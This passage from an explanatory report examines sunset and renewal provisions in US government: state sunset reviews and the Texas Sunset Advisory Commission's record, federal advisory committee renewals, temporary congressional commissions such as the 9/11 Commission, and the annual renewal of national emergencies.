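These numbers are rough because the periods differ, several states contribute only a handful of reviews, and Nevada's figures come from its subcommittee's recommendations, which the legislature may not have followed. Still, a closure rate of 7% per review is low. If a state reviews each board once every ten years, that is about 0.7% a year, while Lewis found a hazard rate of 3.8% a year for federal agencies, few of which had an end date. The comparison is not a fair test, because licensing boards are a different kind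 of body and can also close between reviews. But it gives no reason to think that sunset reviews make state boards short-lived.

Baugus and Bose suggest that the drop from the early years may have come because the first rounds of review dealt with the worst inefficiencies, leaving later rounds less to find. Mississippi's fifteen missing agencies fit this explanation, since a state can remove its defunct agencies only once. It would also help to explain why some states lost interest. The figures fit equally well with the explanation that boards and their licence holders learned how to get through a review. Nobody has followed the same boards through several rounds to find out which is right.

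The effect on spending is also unclear. Baugus and Bose cite a 2009 dissertation by the economist Jonathan Waller, who found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less per person than those without, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Some states report large savings. According to a Nevada study, Minnesota saved $42 for every dollar it spent on reviews. Such estimates depend on what the state would have spent without the reviews, which nobody can observe.

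Baugus and Bose think that legislators value the threat of closure because it gives them bargaining power over agencies that answer to the governor. In what they call an unscientific sample of 15 review reports from several states, seven led to renewal with significant changes, five to renewal with none, two to abolition and one to a postponed decision. These results look more like bargaining than an effort to close agencies. But if legislators wanted the threat, it is odd that Georgia and Kansas dropped automatic termination and kept the reviews. One possible explanation is that the threat also burdens legislators, because every deadline brings the lobbyists back to them.

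### Why Congress never passed a general law

Members of Congress tried to apply the idea to the whole federal government before Colorado acted. Senator Joseph Biden of Delaware introduced the first federal sunset bill in July 1975, and more than 70 followed in that Congress. At hearings in 1976, according to McMurtry, almost every witness supported the principle but had some objection to the procedure. The government's auditors agreed with the aim but doubted that they and the committees could handle the work. By September a sunset bill had 55 cosponsors, a majority of the Senate, but the Rules Committee wanted more time to consider it and the session ended.

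In 1978 the Senate passed a federal sunset bill by 87 votes to 1, but the bill exempted Social Security, Medicare, veterans' benefits and interest on the national debt, among other things. The vote came three days before Congress was due to adjourn, too late for the House to do much with the bill. Senators could therefore support the principle at very little risk. Howard Cannon, who chaired the Rules Committee until 1978, had helped slow the bill down and opposed automatic termination, its most important part. In the 1980s, budget deficits drew Congress's attention to annual spending bills, and interest in sunset legislation faded.

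In 1997 Kevin Brady, a Texas Republican, revived the idea of a federal sunset law by proposing a commission on the Texas model. Its 12 members, eight from Congress and four chosen by congressional leaders, would review every agency at least once in 12 years. An agency would end within a year of its review unless Congress acted to continue it. The Justice Department objected that the bill was unconstitutional because the commission would decide when agencies created by law would end, without Congress passing a law to end them. The department cited *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot change legal rights without passing a bill and presenting it to the president.

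Brady kept reintroducing versions of the bill, and President George W. Bush asked for a sunset commission in his 2005 budget proposals. A House committee approved a bill based on Bush's plan, but the bill went no further. Critics told Congress that it could not carry out so many compulsory reviews properly, and that programmes for the poorest people would be most at risk. A review measure became law around the end of 2010, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it had no provision to force a decision, so Congress, like Georgia and Kansas, accepted evaluation without a deadline.

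The latest attempt is the *Federal Agency Sunset Commission Act of 2025*, which Michael Cloud, another Texas Republican, introduced in the House on 16 January 2025. The National Taxpayers Union's *Reform legislation would help sunset outdated federal programs*, which supports the bill, describes a 13-member commission that would review every agency at least once every 12 years. The commission would submit its schedule of reviews and abolitions to Congress as a joint resolution, which both chambers must pass and the president must sign. This seems to answer the Justice Department's objection, since Congress itself would enact the dates.

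Congress could also avoid end dates by not passing the schedule, since no agency would then have one. Once a date was in force, the bill would allow a two-year extension only by a supermajority of both chambers, so postponing a decision would be harder than renewing the agency. A later Congress could still change that rule with an ordinary law, because one Congress cannot bind the next.

The House sent the bill to two committees on the day Cloud introduced it. As of June 2026, the online legislative tracker Congress Docket still showed that referral as the last action. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

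## The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission

Texas passed its Sunset Act in 1977, a year after Colorado, creating the commission that Kevin Brady wanted Congress to copy. The commission has 12 members. The lieutenant governor, who presides over the state Senate, appoints five senators and one member of the public, and the speaker of the House appoints five representatives and one member of the public. The chair alternates between the two groups every two years. Public members cannot be lobbyists or people whose own business or profession comes up for review during their term. A staff of about 30 carries out the reviews.

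The commission only advises. An agency ends on its sunset date unless both chambers of the legislature pass a bill to continue it, and the governor can veto the bill. These bills usually continue an agency for 12 years, the longest term the act allows.

### How a review runs

Texas legislators meet in regular session for 140 days every odd-numbered year, and the commission schedules its reviews around those sessions. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), 134 bodies are due for review over the next 12 years, or about 22 every two years. An agency due to end on 1 September 2027 had to send the commission a self-evaluation by September 2025. The staff then study the agency for three to eight months and publish their recommendations. The commission holds a public hearing, votes on each recommendation at a later meeting, and has the results drafted into a bill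 for the session that starts in January 2027.

If no bill passes, the agency keeps its full powers for one more year to finish its business. Its rules then expire, and any money it has not spent or committed lapses. The governor names another agency to honour its bonds, leases and contracts. The agency and the state's workforce commission must also make a reasonable effort to find new jobs for its staff. These provisions cover most of what John Gardner of Common Cause asked for on obligations and displaced employees.

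The governor may also choose another agency to administer any law that the closed agency enforced, as long as that law is still in force. The work can therefore continue after the agency closes, without a vote to transfer it. It is certain to stop only if the law expires too.

Some bodies go through the review but cannot be abolished, including agencies created by the state constitution and 16 river authorities, which manage water. Nine of the 12 bodies reviewed for the 2025 session were in this group, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025). The commission has no end date either, so closing it would take a bill. Its reviews now also cover whether an agency uses artificial intelligence and how it oversees that use.

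### The record since 1977

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews. Of these, 42 (7%) led to an agency or programme being abolished outright, and 54 (9%) led to one being abolished with its functions transferred or consolidated elsewhere. The body continued in the other 84%.

These are rates per review, and an agency that existed in 1977 could have had four reviews by now on a 12-year cycle. If 100 agencies each faced a 7% chance of outright closure at every review, about 75 would survive all four. If transfers count as well, the chance of ending rises to 16% at each review, and only about half would survive. The true shares are unknown, because the commission's headline figures don't show how many separate agencies the 603 reviews covered. The 603 also include reviews of bodies that could not be abolished, which lowers the rates.

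A rate of 7% per review, spread over 12 years, is about 0.6% a year, and 16% is about 1.4%. The true yearly rates are somewhat higher because many agencies come up for review early, but like the closure rates in other states, they are probably still well below Lewis's 3.8% for federal agencies.

Most of the outright closures came early. Of the 42 to date, the Sunset Advisory Commission had already reported 37 by about 2013, along with 42 transfers, which leaves only five closures in the twelve years since. Some of those five may be programmes, because the older count mentions only agencies. In 1985, 32 agencies were due to end and the legislature abolished six, according to the Commission's report on that session. In 1989 it could have abolished 27, and it closed three outright and transferred two. In 2013 it transferred one of 20 and closed none outright, and in 2025 it transferred one of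 three. The first bodies to go were often tiny, such as the Battleship Texas Commission and the Civil Air Patrol Commission. As in other states, the early rounds may have removed the agencies that nobody would defend.

The commission also claims that its work since 1985 has produced $1.1 billion in state and federal savings and extra revenue, or $17 for every dollar the legislature has given it. The commission produces these estimates itself, and they are forecasts. In about 2013 it explained that it drew them from fiscal notes, the official predictions of what a bill will cost or save, issued before the bill takes effect.

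The commission added about $135 million to its total for the 2025 session's changes, nearly all of it from one bill on the state prison department. The bill requires the department to plan how to place prisoners in rehabilitation programmes faster, which the commission's staff estimated would save more than $147 million over five years. Over the first two years, the 2025 changes cost the state a net $1.8 million. The savings will appear only if the prisons shorten the delays, but the commission has already counted them. It counted nothing for abolishing the Lottery Commission because its staff could not determine the effect on the budget.

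| Date of the figures | Abolished outright | Abolished with transfer | Claimed benefit | Claimed return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2013 | 37 | 42 | $946 million | $25 |
| 2017 | 38 | 46 | $980 million | not given |
| 2025 | 42 | 54 | $1.1 billion | $17 |

The 2017 figures come from Mulverhill's *The Texas Sunset Review Process* (2017), an article in the state comptroller's magazine. The claimed return has fallen because the commission's spending has grown faster than its savings. The commission had spent $37.2 million by 2013, and a return of $17 per dollar on $1.1 billion in savings implies that it had spent about $65 million by 2025. On these numbers, an extra $28 million of spending brought about $150 million more in savings, or between $5 and $6 per dollar. This calculation is rough because the earlier count starts in 1982 and the later one in 1985. The spending figures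 also leave out the time that agencies spend answering the reviewers.

### The medical board and the bathroom bill

In 2017 the legislature passed 17 sunset bills but left five agencies without one. The Texas Tribune's *Here’s everything you need to know about the must-pass “sunset” bills* (2017) lists them as the Texas Medical Board and the boards that license social workers, psychologists, professional counsellors, and marriage and family therapists. Together they licensed about 205,000 people.

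Near the end of a session, the Texas legislature routinely passes a "safety net" bill that gives a short extension to any agency whose own bill has failed. In 2017 the House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative members, delayed business until the House's safety net bill missed its deadline, as The Texas Tribune (2017) reported. That left only the Senate's version, which Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick refused to bring up unless the House passed two other bills, one restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use and one requiring voters to approve large increases in local property taxes.

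The House refused and tried to bypass him by adding the renewals to two other bills, one on agencies' reporting duties and one extending a task force on deaths in pregnancy and childbirth. The Austin Chronicle's *Lege Lines* (2017) reports that the Senate would not accept either. The regular session ended with the five agencies due to lapse on 1 September.

The extra year for winding up would not have solved the problem for doctors, because the Medical Practice Act, which requires doctors to hold a licence, was due to expire on the same day. Joey Longley, a former director of the sunset commission, told the Tribune that Texas would still have doctors, but no law to stop other people from calling themselves doctors.

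Governor Greg Abbott called a special session for July and put the renewals first on the agenda, ahead of about 20 other proposals. On 11 August the House passed them unanimously, and Abbott signed them the same day, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Medical Board Renewed; Special Session Ends*. Patrick got neither of the bills he had demanded, as the bathroom bill failed in the special session and the two chambers could not agree on the property tax measure.

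Baugus and Bose describe bargaining between the legislature and the governor, but in 2017 the two chambers bargained with each other over a subject unrelated to medicine. One person who controls the Senate's agenda can block a renewal, so an end date also gives that person a threat to use in unrelated disputes. The threat turned out to be weak in this case because nobody believed that Texas would stop licensing doctors. Something similar happened in 2009, when a safety net bill covering the transportation department failed and a special session had to rescue it.

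The commission got what it wanted for four of the five boards. It had found backlogs in their handling of licences and complaints, and in 2019 the legislature merged these four mental health boards into the Behavioral Health Executive Council.

The plumbing board came closer to ending. In 2019 legislators twice failed to pass its renewal and left it out of the safety net bill. The Texas Tribune's *Texas plumbing board and laws abolished after legislative strife* (2019) explains that the law on licensing plumbers was due to expire as well, so the board would have had little to do in its final year. A sunset law should work this way if the legislature can't agree. But Abbott then extended the board past its end date by executive order. He used a power to suspend regulatory statutes during a disaster, citing the rebuilding after Hurricane Harvey, which had struck two years earlier. The board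 still exists, and its next review is due in 2033.

### The lottery without its commission

The Texas Lottery Commission's sunset bill failed in 2003 and 2005, and each time the legislature continued the agency through separate legislation. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Texas Lottery Commission* (2024) found that the agency's governing board was often passive and left the agency without a clear vision for its future. The report still recommended continuing the agency for 12 years, with a limited review after four.

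Two jackpots then changed the politics. In 2023 one group won $95 million by buying 99% of the roughly 26 million possible number combinations in a draw. Shops linked to lottery couriers, which are companies that sell tickets online, helped the group. In 2025 a woman won $83.5 million with a ticket bought through a courier. Senators accused the agency of ignoring money laundering and illegal sales, and several of its senior officials resigned.

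Neither of the two sunset bills for the Lottery Commission passed. Instead the Senate allowed a new bill, Senate Bill 3070, almost two months after the filing deadline. It abolished the commission on 1 September 2025 and moved the lottery and charity bingo regulation to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. The House rejected an amendment to end the lottery, then passed the bill 110 to 29, as The Texas Tribune's *Legislature clears the way for Texas Lottery to continue* (2025) reports.

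Most of the lottery's nearly 300 employees kept the same jobs in the same office, according to The Texas Tribune's *Spared from dissolution, Texas Lottery gets a second chance under new management* (2025). The agency's rules moved to the new department a month later. The legislature did ban couriers and cap the number of tickets one person can buy at a time. It kept the games mainly for their revenue. By July the lottery had paid about $1.4 billion to the state's school fund that year.

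Because the sunset bills failed, the agency would have closed without Senate Bill 3070, so the end date did force a decision. The bill removed the board but kept the agency's work. The sunset commission counts this as one of the 54 closures with transfer.

The new act also sets an end date for the lottery itself. Unless the legislature continues it, the lottery ends on 1 September 2029 and the chapter of law governing it expires. The Senate had first set the date at 2027, which Patrick called a "two-year lease on life". The sunset commission had recommended the opposite, removing the expiry date from the agency's statutes.

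The act limits the staff's review before that date to four subjects, including whether the department can protect the integrity of the games and whether it is the right agency to run them. Whether Texas should have a lottery at all is not among them, so legislators will have to consider that question without the commission's advice.

### Bills that have to pass

Legislators are reluctant to let a large agency's continuation bill fail, which makes it attractive to anyone with an idea that cannot pass alone. In 2009 the bill to continue the transportation department drew 222 amendments, including ones on local petrol taxes and red-light cameras, and it failed after months of work. Ramsey (2016), in *Texas Legislative Review Process in Need of a Review of Its Own*, explains that the rules allowed these amendments because an amendment only has to fit the subject in the bill's title. This title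 covered the "continuation and functions" of a department with very broad functions.

The failure of a sunset bill can benefit the industry an agency regulates. Joe Straus, then speaker of the House, told Ramsey that the failure of a sunset bill for the Railroad Commission was "certainly a lobby victory". The commission regulates oil and gas, and the industry had fought a proposal to move the commission's hearings to a more independent office. If a reform bill fails, the legislature can extend the agency through other legislation, without the reforms. It did this in 2013 for the Railroad Commission and the Texas Education Agency. By 2016 it had not passed a sunset bill for the education agency in more than 25 years, despite repeated reviews of the agency.

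In 1993 Governor Ann Richards was trying to clean up insurance regulation when the insurance agency came up for sunset review. Her appointees said that answering the reviewers took up much of their staff's time, while lobbyists used the review to try to undo her changes. In *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?*, McNeely quotes her calling the process "the lobbyists' full-employment act". Richards, the lieutenant governor and the speaker all backed a bill to abolish the sunset commission, but the commission survived.

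Some conservatives now object that the reviews expand government. *Sunset Review* (2019), from the conservative think tank the Texas Public Policy Foundation, argues that the commission once removed many archaic agencies but now closes few, while interest groups use its bills to pass provisions that could not pass alone. The foundation proposes repealing two sections of the Sunset Act so that the legislature no longer needs to pass these bills. This would probably not work, because the end dates are in each agency's own statute and would remain. One of the two sections lets the legislature continue an agency for up to 12 years, and the other closes an agency's advisory committees along with it. Removing the end dates as well would leave Texas with reviews but no deadline, like Georgia and Kansas.

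In its defence, the commission says that closing agencies is only part of its job. Jennifer Jones, then its deputy director, told Mulverhill that the legislature continues most agencies, which makes the recommended improvements all the more important. She said that about 80% of the commission's recommendations had become law in recent years, compared with about 20% of bills in general. For example, after a review of the alcohol regulator, the legislature cut the number of licences and permits from 75 to 36. Over two sessions it also abolished 68 types of licence, registration and permit, held by more than 100,000 businesses and individuals.

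Jones's comparison favours the commission, since most bills do not start with months of staff research and the backing of a panel that includes ten legislators. It also compares individual recommendations with whole bills. Both the defence and the criticism rely on the fact that a must-pass bill can carry a difficult reform as easily as a lobbyist's amendment.

Some bodies under sunset review cannot be abolished, so legislators can let their sunset bills fail without closing them. These bodies offer a rough test of how much the threat of closure matters. The governor vetoed the sunset bill for one of them, the Texas Ethics Commission, in 2013, and its 2025 bill failed to pass. The commission carried on both times, with its next review 12 years away. Yet in 2025 the legislature passed bills for all four river authorities under review, which it could not abolish either. None of those four bills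 affected the state budget. The threat may matter most where a reform has determined opponents, but half a dozen bills are too few to tell.

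## Federal advisory committees and study commissions

An agency under the Texas Sunset Act needs a new law to continue past its end date. Hundreds of federal advisory committees also reach an end date every two years, but the official who created a committee can renew it without asking Congress.

Advisory committees bring in people from outside the government to advise the president or a department. Some judge applications for research grants and others comment on policy, but none can make the final decision. *Federal Advisory Committees* (Ginsberg and Burgat, 2016) traces the practice to 1794, when George Washington appointed commissioners to investigate the Whiskey Rebellion, a revolt against a tax on spirits.

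By 1970 there were so many advisory committees that the House Committee on Government Operations called for a general policy on when they were worth the time and expense, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024). Members of Congress also complained that committees duplicated each other's work and met in private. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 therefore required open meetings, a balanced membership and a written charter for each committee. Congress also wanted to keep the number of committees to the minimum necessary, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (Stevens, 1997), testimony from Congress's audit office, the GAO.

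### The two-year limit

Under Section 1013 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, a federal advisory committee ends two years after it begins unless the president or the official who created it renews it first. Each renewal lasts no more than two years. When Congress creates a committee by law, that law can set a different term or none at all.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) explains that a committee Congress has exempted from the two-year rule can exist indefinitely, and that only another act of Congress can close it. Its department must still file a new charter every two years. Without one, the committee can't do any business, but it still legally exists.

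The renewal procedure is most demanding for discretionary committees, which a department head is free to create or close. *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations that the government rewrote that December, describes what a hypothetical Flood Forecasting Committee at the Commerce Department, begun on 1 March 2026, would have to do before 1 March 2028.

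To renew a committee, a department writes a statement arguing that the committee is essential to the department's business and that the advice isn't available elsewhere in the government. The statement also lists the committee's costs, its achievements and the reasons to renew it. The head of the department approves the statement and sends it to the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees advisory committees, with a copy to the White House budget office. The GSA may reply with an assessment, but it has no veto under the rules.

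The department then publishes its statement and any GSA assessment in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. At least seven days later, it files a new charter with several offices, including the House and Senate committees that oversee the department. Those committees don't vote on the charter, and the next two years start on the filing date.

If the department misses the deadline, the Flood Forecasting Committee ends, but the department can re-establish it by the same procedure. A missed deadline may therefore interrupt the committee's work for only a few weeks. The rules also do not give anyone a right to enforce them in court.

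The department that wants the advice makes the case for renewing a committee, approves the renewal and pays for the committee. The renewal procedure can still close a committee if nobody in the department cares enough to do the paperwork, but it is unlikely to close one that the department finds useful and the public doesn't need.

### How many committees end

The number of committees has barely changed in two decades. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2016) counted between 907 and 1,029 active committees in every fiscal year from 2004 to 2015. Together they had about 70,000 members in a typical year. In 2015, half of the members reviewed grant applications and contract proposals for the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. The 1,009 committees active that year cost $367 million, or about $364,000 each.

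Counting how many committees end is harder because the president no longer has to send Congress a yearly report on changes in them. The Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995 ended that requirement in 2000, according to an archived notice, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) Annual Report*. For later years, the number that ended has to be worked out from the totals.

The Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* (2015) reports that Congress had required or authorised 705 of the committees that existed in 2014, or 71.3%, which implies a total of 989. Another 42 began in 2015, which would have brought the total to 1,031 if none had ended. The total was about 1,009, so about 22 committees ended, or 2%.

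That was probably a low year. The total rose from 981 in 2004 to 1,009 in 2015. Over the eleven years after 2004, 147 committees began in 2010, 42 in 2015 and at least 23 in each of the other years, so at least 396 began and at least 368 ended. That is at least 33 endings a year, or about 3.4% of committees. If 66 began in each of the other years, as in 2004, the rate was nearly 7%. These figures count mergers as endings and rely on departments' reports, which the Congressional Research Service did not check.

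Lewis found that federal agencies, few of which had an end date, ended at a rate of 3.8%. Committees that face a deadline every two years seem to end at a similar rate, or at most about twice that. Even if they end more often, the deadline may not be the reason, since a committee has few staff and is easy to close.

The law seems to have had a much larger effect early on. Committees that existed when it took effect had until 5 January 1975 to win renewal. In 1974, 299 committees expired or closed and 239 began. There were 1,159 committees at the end of 1976, and if the total was similar in 1974, about a quarter ended that year. As in Mississippi and Texas, the first round may have removed the committees that nobody would defend.

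Few of the 22 committees that ended in 2015 can have been ones that Congress required. The number of required committees rose by 24 that year, but records show Congress creating only 20 new ones, so some committees must have changed category. Agencies may be unable to close a committee they want to end. The GAO's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1998) reported that agencies had identified 26 committees they thought should end but that Congress required them to keep, about 6% of all the committees Congress required.

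### Orders to cut

Presidents have closed far more committees by ordering cuts. Jimmy Carter ordered a review in 1977, and by the end of that year the number of committees had fallen by 284, or about a quarter, to 875, according to the White House's *Announcement of Federal Advisory Committee Reductions* (1978). Departments merged some committees rather than closing them, so the fall overstates how much advice the government gave up.

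In February 1993 Bill Clinton ordered departments to end a third of their discretionary committees by the end of the fiscal year. The GAO found in 1997 that the total number of committees had fallen by about a third since 1993. But costs had risen, and committees had more members on average, perhaps because departments had merged committees to meet the target. The 963 that remained in 1997 were more than Carter had left in place, so the total must have grown again between the two orders.

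Clinton's cut lasted better than Carter's because it came with a ceiling of 534 discretionary committees across the government. The number was still well below that in fiscal year 1998, according to Clinton's (2000) *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Report on Federal Advisory Committees*. The ceiling seems to have worked mainly by discouraging requests. Seven agencies told the GAO that it had deterred them from creating committees, and the White House budget office approved all four requests from agencies to exceed their limits.

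In 2019 Donald Trump ordered departments to end at least a third of their discretionary committees by 30 September. If the government still had more than 350 of these committees in total, a department needed a waiver to create a new one. Joe Biden revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2021.

| Fiscal year | Required by Congress | Set up by presidential order | Discretionary | Total |
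|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 459 | 37 | 485 | 981 |
| 2015 | 539 | 42 | 428 | 1,009 |
| 2023 | about 590 | about 30 | about 400 | 1,021 |

The 2023 figures come from rounded percentages in Stuessy and Marchsteiner. Cutting a third of the discretionary committees that existed in 2015 would have left about 285. By 2023 there were about 400, so departments either never cut that many or had replaced many of them.

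The total has stayed near 1,000 because Congress has added committees while departments have cut them. Since 2004, the number of discretionary committees has fallen by almost a fifth, while the number of committees required by Congress, which a presidential order can't close, has risen by more than a quarter.

In February 2025, Trump ordered several named committees to close, including one on long COVID. The new renewal rules followed in December.

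At an ordinary renewal, a department considers one cheap committee and asks whether it is of any use, and the answer is usually yes. Under an order to cut a third of its committees, the department instead has to decide which are worth least. But such a quota is crude, because it can force a department to close useful committees or let it keep useless ones.

### Commissions that write one report

Congress also sets up temporary commissions to study a problem or investigate an event, report on it and dissolve. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) lists 174 created since 1989, including some that organise commemorations. Most commission members are unpaid.

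The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2017) gives the deadlines for the 107 commissions created up to 2016. The deadlines ranged from 120 days to four and a half years.

| Time allowed for the final report | Commissions |
|---|---|
| One year or less | 41 |
| More than one year, up to two | 46 |
| More than two years | 14 |
| No deadline or no final report | 6 |

A commission can last longer than its deadline suggests, because the time often starts to run only at its first meeting. Straus (2022), in *Designing Congressional Commissions*, uses the example of the Veterans' Disability Benefits Commission, created in 2003. Its act allowed 60 days to appoint the members, 30 more to hold the first meeting and 15 months from then to report. The commission would end 60 days after reporting, about 20 months after the act if every step took the full time allowed. If the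 report is late, the end date moves too, so a commission whose end date is set this way has some control over when it ends.

Congress sometimes extends commissions. In 2021, for example, it extended one on synthetic opioid trafficking that it had created in 2019. How often this happens is unknown, because the Congressional Research Service leaves reauthorised commissions out of its lists for later years.

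Congress can also bring back a commission whose work seemed to end with a report, if its sponsors want another report. In 2000 it created a commission to assess the threat of an attack by electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics. It passed another act for the commission in 2006, then replaced the commission in 2017 with a new one with almost the same name and subject.

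### The 9/11 Commission

The best-known of these bodies is the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, or 9/11 Commission, which Congress created on 27 November 2002. It was to establish the facts and causes of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and recommend how to prevent others. Congressional leaders and the president had 18 days, until 15 December, to appoint its ten members.

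The 9/11 Commission had 80 full-time staff and the power to compel witnesses to testify. *Information Access for Congressional Advisory Commissions* (Straus and Wolanin, 2022) quotes the commission's own account that it reviewed more than 2.5 million pages of documents, conducted more than 1,200 interviews in ten countries and held 19 days of hearings. Its founding act gave it 18 months, until late May 2004. It asked for more time, and Congress gave it another 60 days.

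The commission published its report in July 2004 and closed the following month. *Congressional Commissions* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) counts 48 recommendations in the report. The commission had been extended only once, by two months. Its investigation was over, and it had no continuing programme for which its staff could seek money.

After the 9/11 Commission's legal powers ended on schedule, its members set up a private body, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, to press the government to adopt the commission's recommendations. The project relied on private money and, unlike the commission, could not compel anyone to testify. In December 2005 it published a report card that graded the government's progress, and then it closed too.

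### The task or the date

Most study commissions have two years or less to report, and a discretionary advisory committee has at most two years before it needs renewing. Yet the commissions usually dissolve and the committees usually continue, so a short term alone can't explain the difference. The difference may come from their tasks. A commission has nothing left to do once it delivers its report, while a panel that reviews grant applications receives new ones every year. In 2015, 90 of the 1,009 advisory committees reported grant review as their main function, and only four were negotiating the text of a regulation, a job with a natural end.

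However, a commission also needs an act of Congress to continue, whereas a department head can renew a discretionary committee. The comparison also favours commissions by definition, since the Congressional Research Service counts a body as a congressional commission only if it is temporary. Lewis's temporary agencies closed faster than others, but they too had finite tasks, so their temporary status may not be why they closed sooner.

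A fairer test would compare bodies that all need an act of Congress to continue but have different tasks. The Pentagon revises its national defence strategy every few years, and Congress created commissions to review it in 2016, 2021 and 2025. Congress also created commissions on the country's nuclear policy, or "strategic posture", in 2008 and 2021. Each time, it set up a new commission with new appointments instead of a permanent staff. A recurring task therefore does not have to produce a permanent body, as long as continuing requires a new decision by someone other than the body or the department it advises.

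According to the Congressional Research Service, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how government works, advises Congress to either state how long a new advisory committee will last or define its mission clearly and end the committee when the mission is complete. Ending on completion suits a committee that has one report to write. A grant panel's mission is never complete, so only an end date can force a decision about whether to continue it.

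## Emergency and surveillance powers that must be renewed

American emergency and surveillance powers differ in who renews them. A president can continue a national emergency for another year by signing a notice, much as a department head can renew a committee they created. But several surveillance powers have had expiry dates that only a new law from Congress could extend.

Both systems have roots in the 1970s. Senator Frank Church of Idaho co-chaired the inquiry that led to the emergencies law and chaired another, into abuses by the intelligence agencies, that led to the first law on foreign intelligence surveillance.

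### Emergencies that the president renews

Declaring a national emergency gives a president access to more than a hundred special powers under various federal laws. In 1973 Church's committee found four emergencies still in force. Franklin Roosevelt had declared the oldest during the banking crisis of 1933, Harry Truman had declared another during the Korean War, and Richard Nixon had declared two, over a postal strike and the balance of payments. None had an end date, so about 470 special provisions remained available, in some cases decades after the crisis had passed.

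The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers that rested on those four emergencies, after a two-year delay, and set rules for new ones. An emergency now lapses on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. The president can also end it at any time. The original act also let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and no presidential signature. It required each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on whether the emergency should end.

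The Supreme Court struck down Congress's legislative veto in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*, a ruling the Justice Department later cited against Kevin Brady's sunset commission. Until then, Congress could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which took 51 senators and 218 representatives if every member voted. In 1985 Congress replaced this with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes, so 34 senators are enough to preserve an emergency the president wants to keep.

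The six-month duty remained in the law, but neither chamber held a vote under it until 2019. In the 1980s, businesses hurt by an embargo on Nicaragua argued in court that the emergency used to justify the embargo had ended because Congress had never met to consider it. A federal appeals court disagreed in *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1987). An emergency continues if Congress does nothing, unlike a Texas agency, which ends unless legislators renew it.

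The oldest US national emergency still in force dates from 14 November 1979, when Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran ten days after students seized the American embassy in Tehran. He used it to freeze the Iranian government's assets. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981 under agreements reached the day before, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency. Donald Trump signed the 47th renewal on 3 November 2026, and all eight presidents since 1979 have signed at least one.

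The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) is seven sentences long. Trump said he was continuing the emergency because relations with Iran are not yet normal and the two countries are still carrying out the 1981 agreements. The notice also distinguishes this emergency from one declared over Iran in 1995, which he had renewed in March. Ending either emergency would leave the other in force.

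Presidents have declared roughly 90 emergencies under the 1976 act, and about 50 were in force in 2026. The totals are approximate because presidents sometimes widen an old emergency instead of declaring a new one. The oldest still in force, after the one on Iran, dates from 1994 and concerns the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The emergency George W. Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 has been renewed more than 20 times.

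About 40 emergencies have therefore ended in half a century. Presidents ended most of them because policy had changed, as George H. W. Bush did with Nicaragua in 1990 and Donald Trump did with Syria in 2025. Others lapsed because nobody renewed them, including Barack Obama's emergency over swine flu, which lasted one year. Congress has ended only one, the COVID-19 emergency, through a joint resolution that Joe Biden signed in April 2023. Biden had opposed the resolution but had already planned to end the emergency the following month.

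Most of these emergencies are sanctions programmes, which is the best defence of renewing them for so long. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president freeze property and block trade, but only during a declared emergency. A president who wants to keep sanctions on arms traffickers must therefore keep renewing the emergency or ask Congress for a new law. Congress often supports the sanctions, so it has little reason to object. Still, the annual deadline was meant to prompt a review of whether the emergency was over, and that review is left to the president, who uses the powers.

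### Congress and the courts push back

The first serious test came in 2019, when Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund. Both chambers voted to end it, the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him. He vetoed a second resolution that autumn. Under the 1976 design, the first resolution would have ended the emergency, but it lasted until Biden ended it in 2021.

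In 2025 Trump used national emergencies to impose tariffs on most of the world. In April the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada, and in October it voted to end three emergencies, including that one again. House leaders avoided a vote by changing how days were counted. Once a member introduces a resolution to end an emergency, the National Emergencies Act gives a committee 15 calendar days to report it and the chamber three more to vote. In March 2025 the House passed a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days toward these deadlines, and it later did the same for other tariffs.

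An attempt to extend this arrangement failed 214 to 217 in February 2026. The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canadian emergency, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

Nine days later the Supreme Court limited the tariffs more than any of these votes had. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* it held by six to three that the 1977 act does not authorise a president to impose tariffs. The justices ruled on what an emergency allows a president to do and did not decide whether the trade deficit was a real emergency. A ruling like this one narrows the president's powers but leaves the emergency declarations in force.

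Several members of Congress have proposed changing the default instead. The ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced in 2019, would end a new emergency after 30 days unless both chambers voted to continue it, and would require another vote every year. Opponents of an emergency would then need to block one vote instead of winning two-thirds of each chamber. The proposal has not become law.

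### The Patriot Act powers that expired

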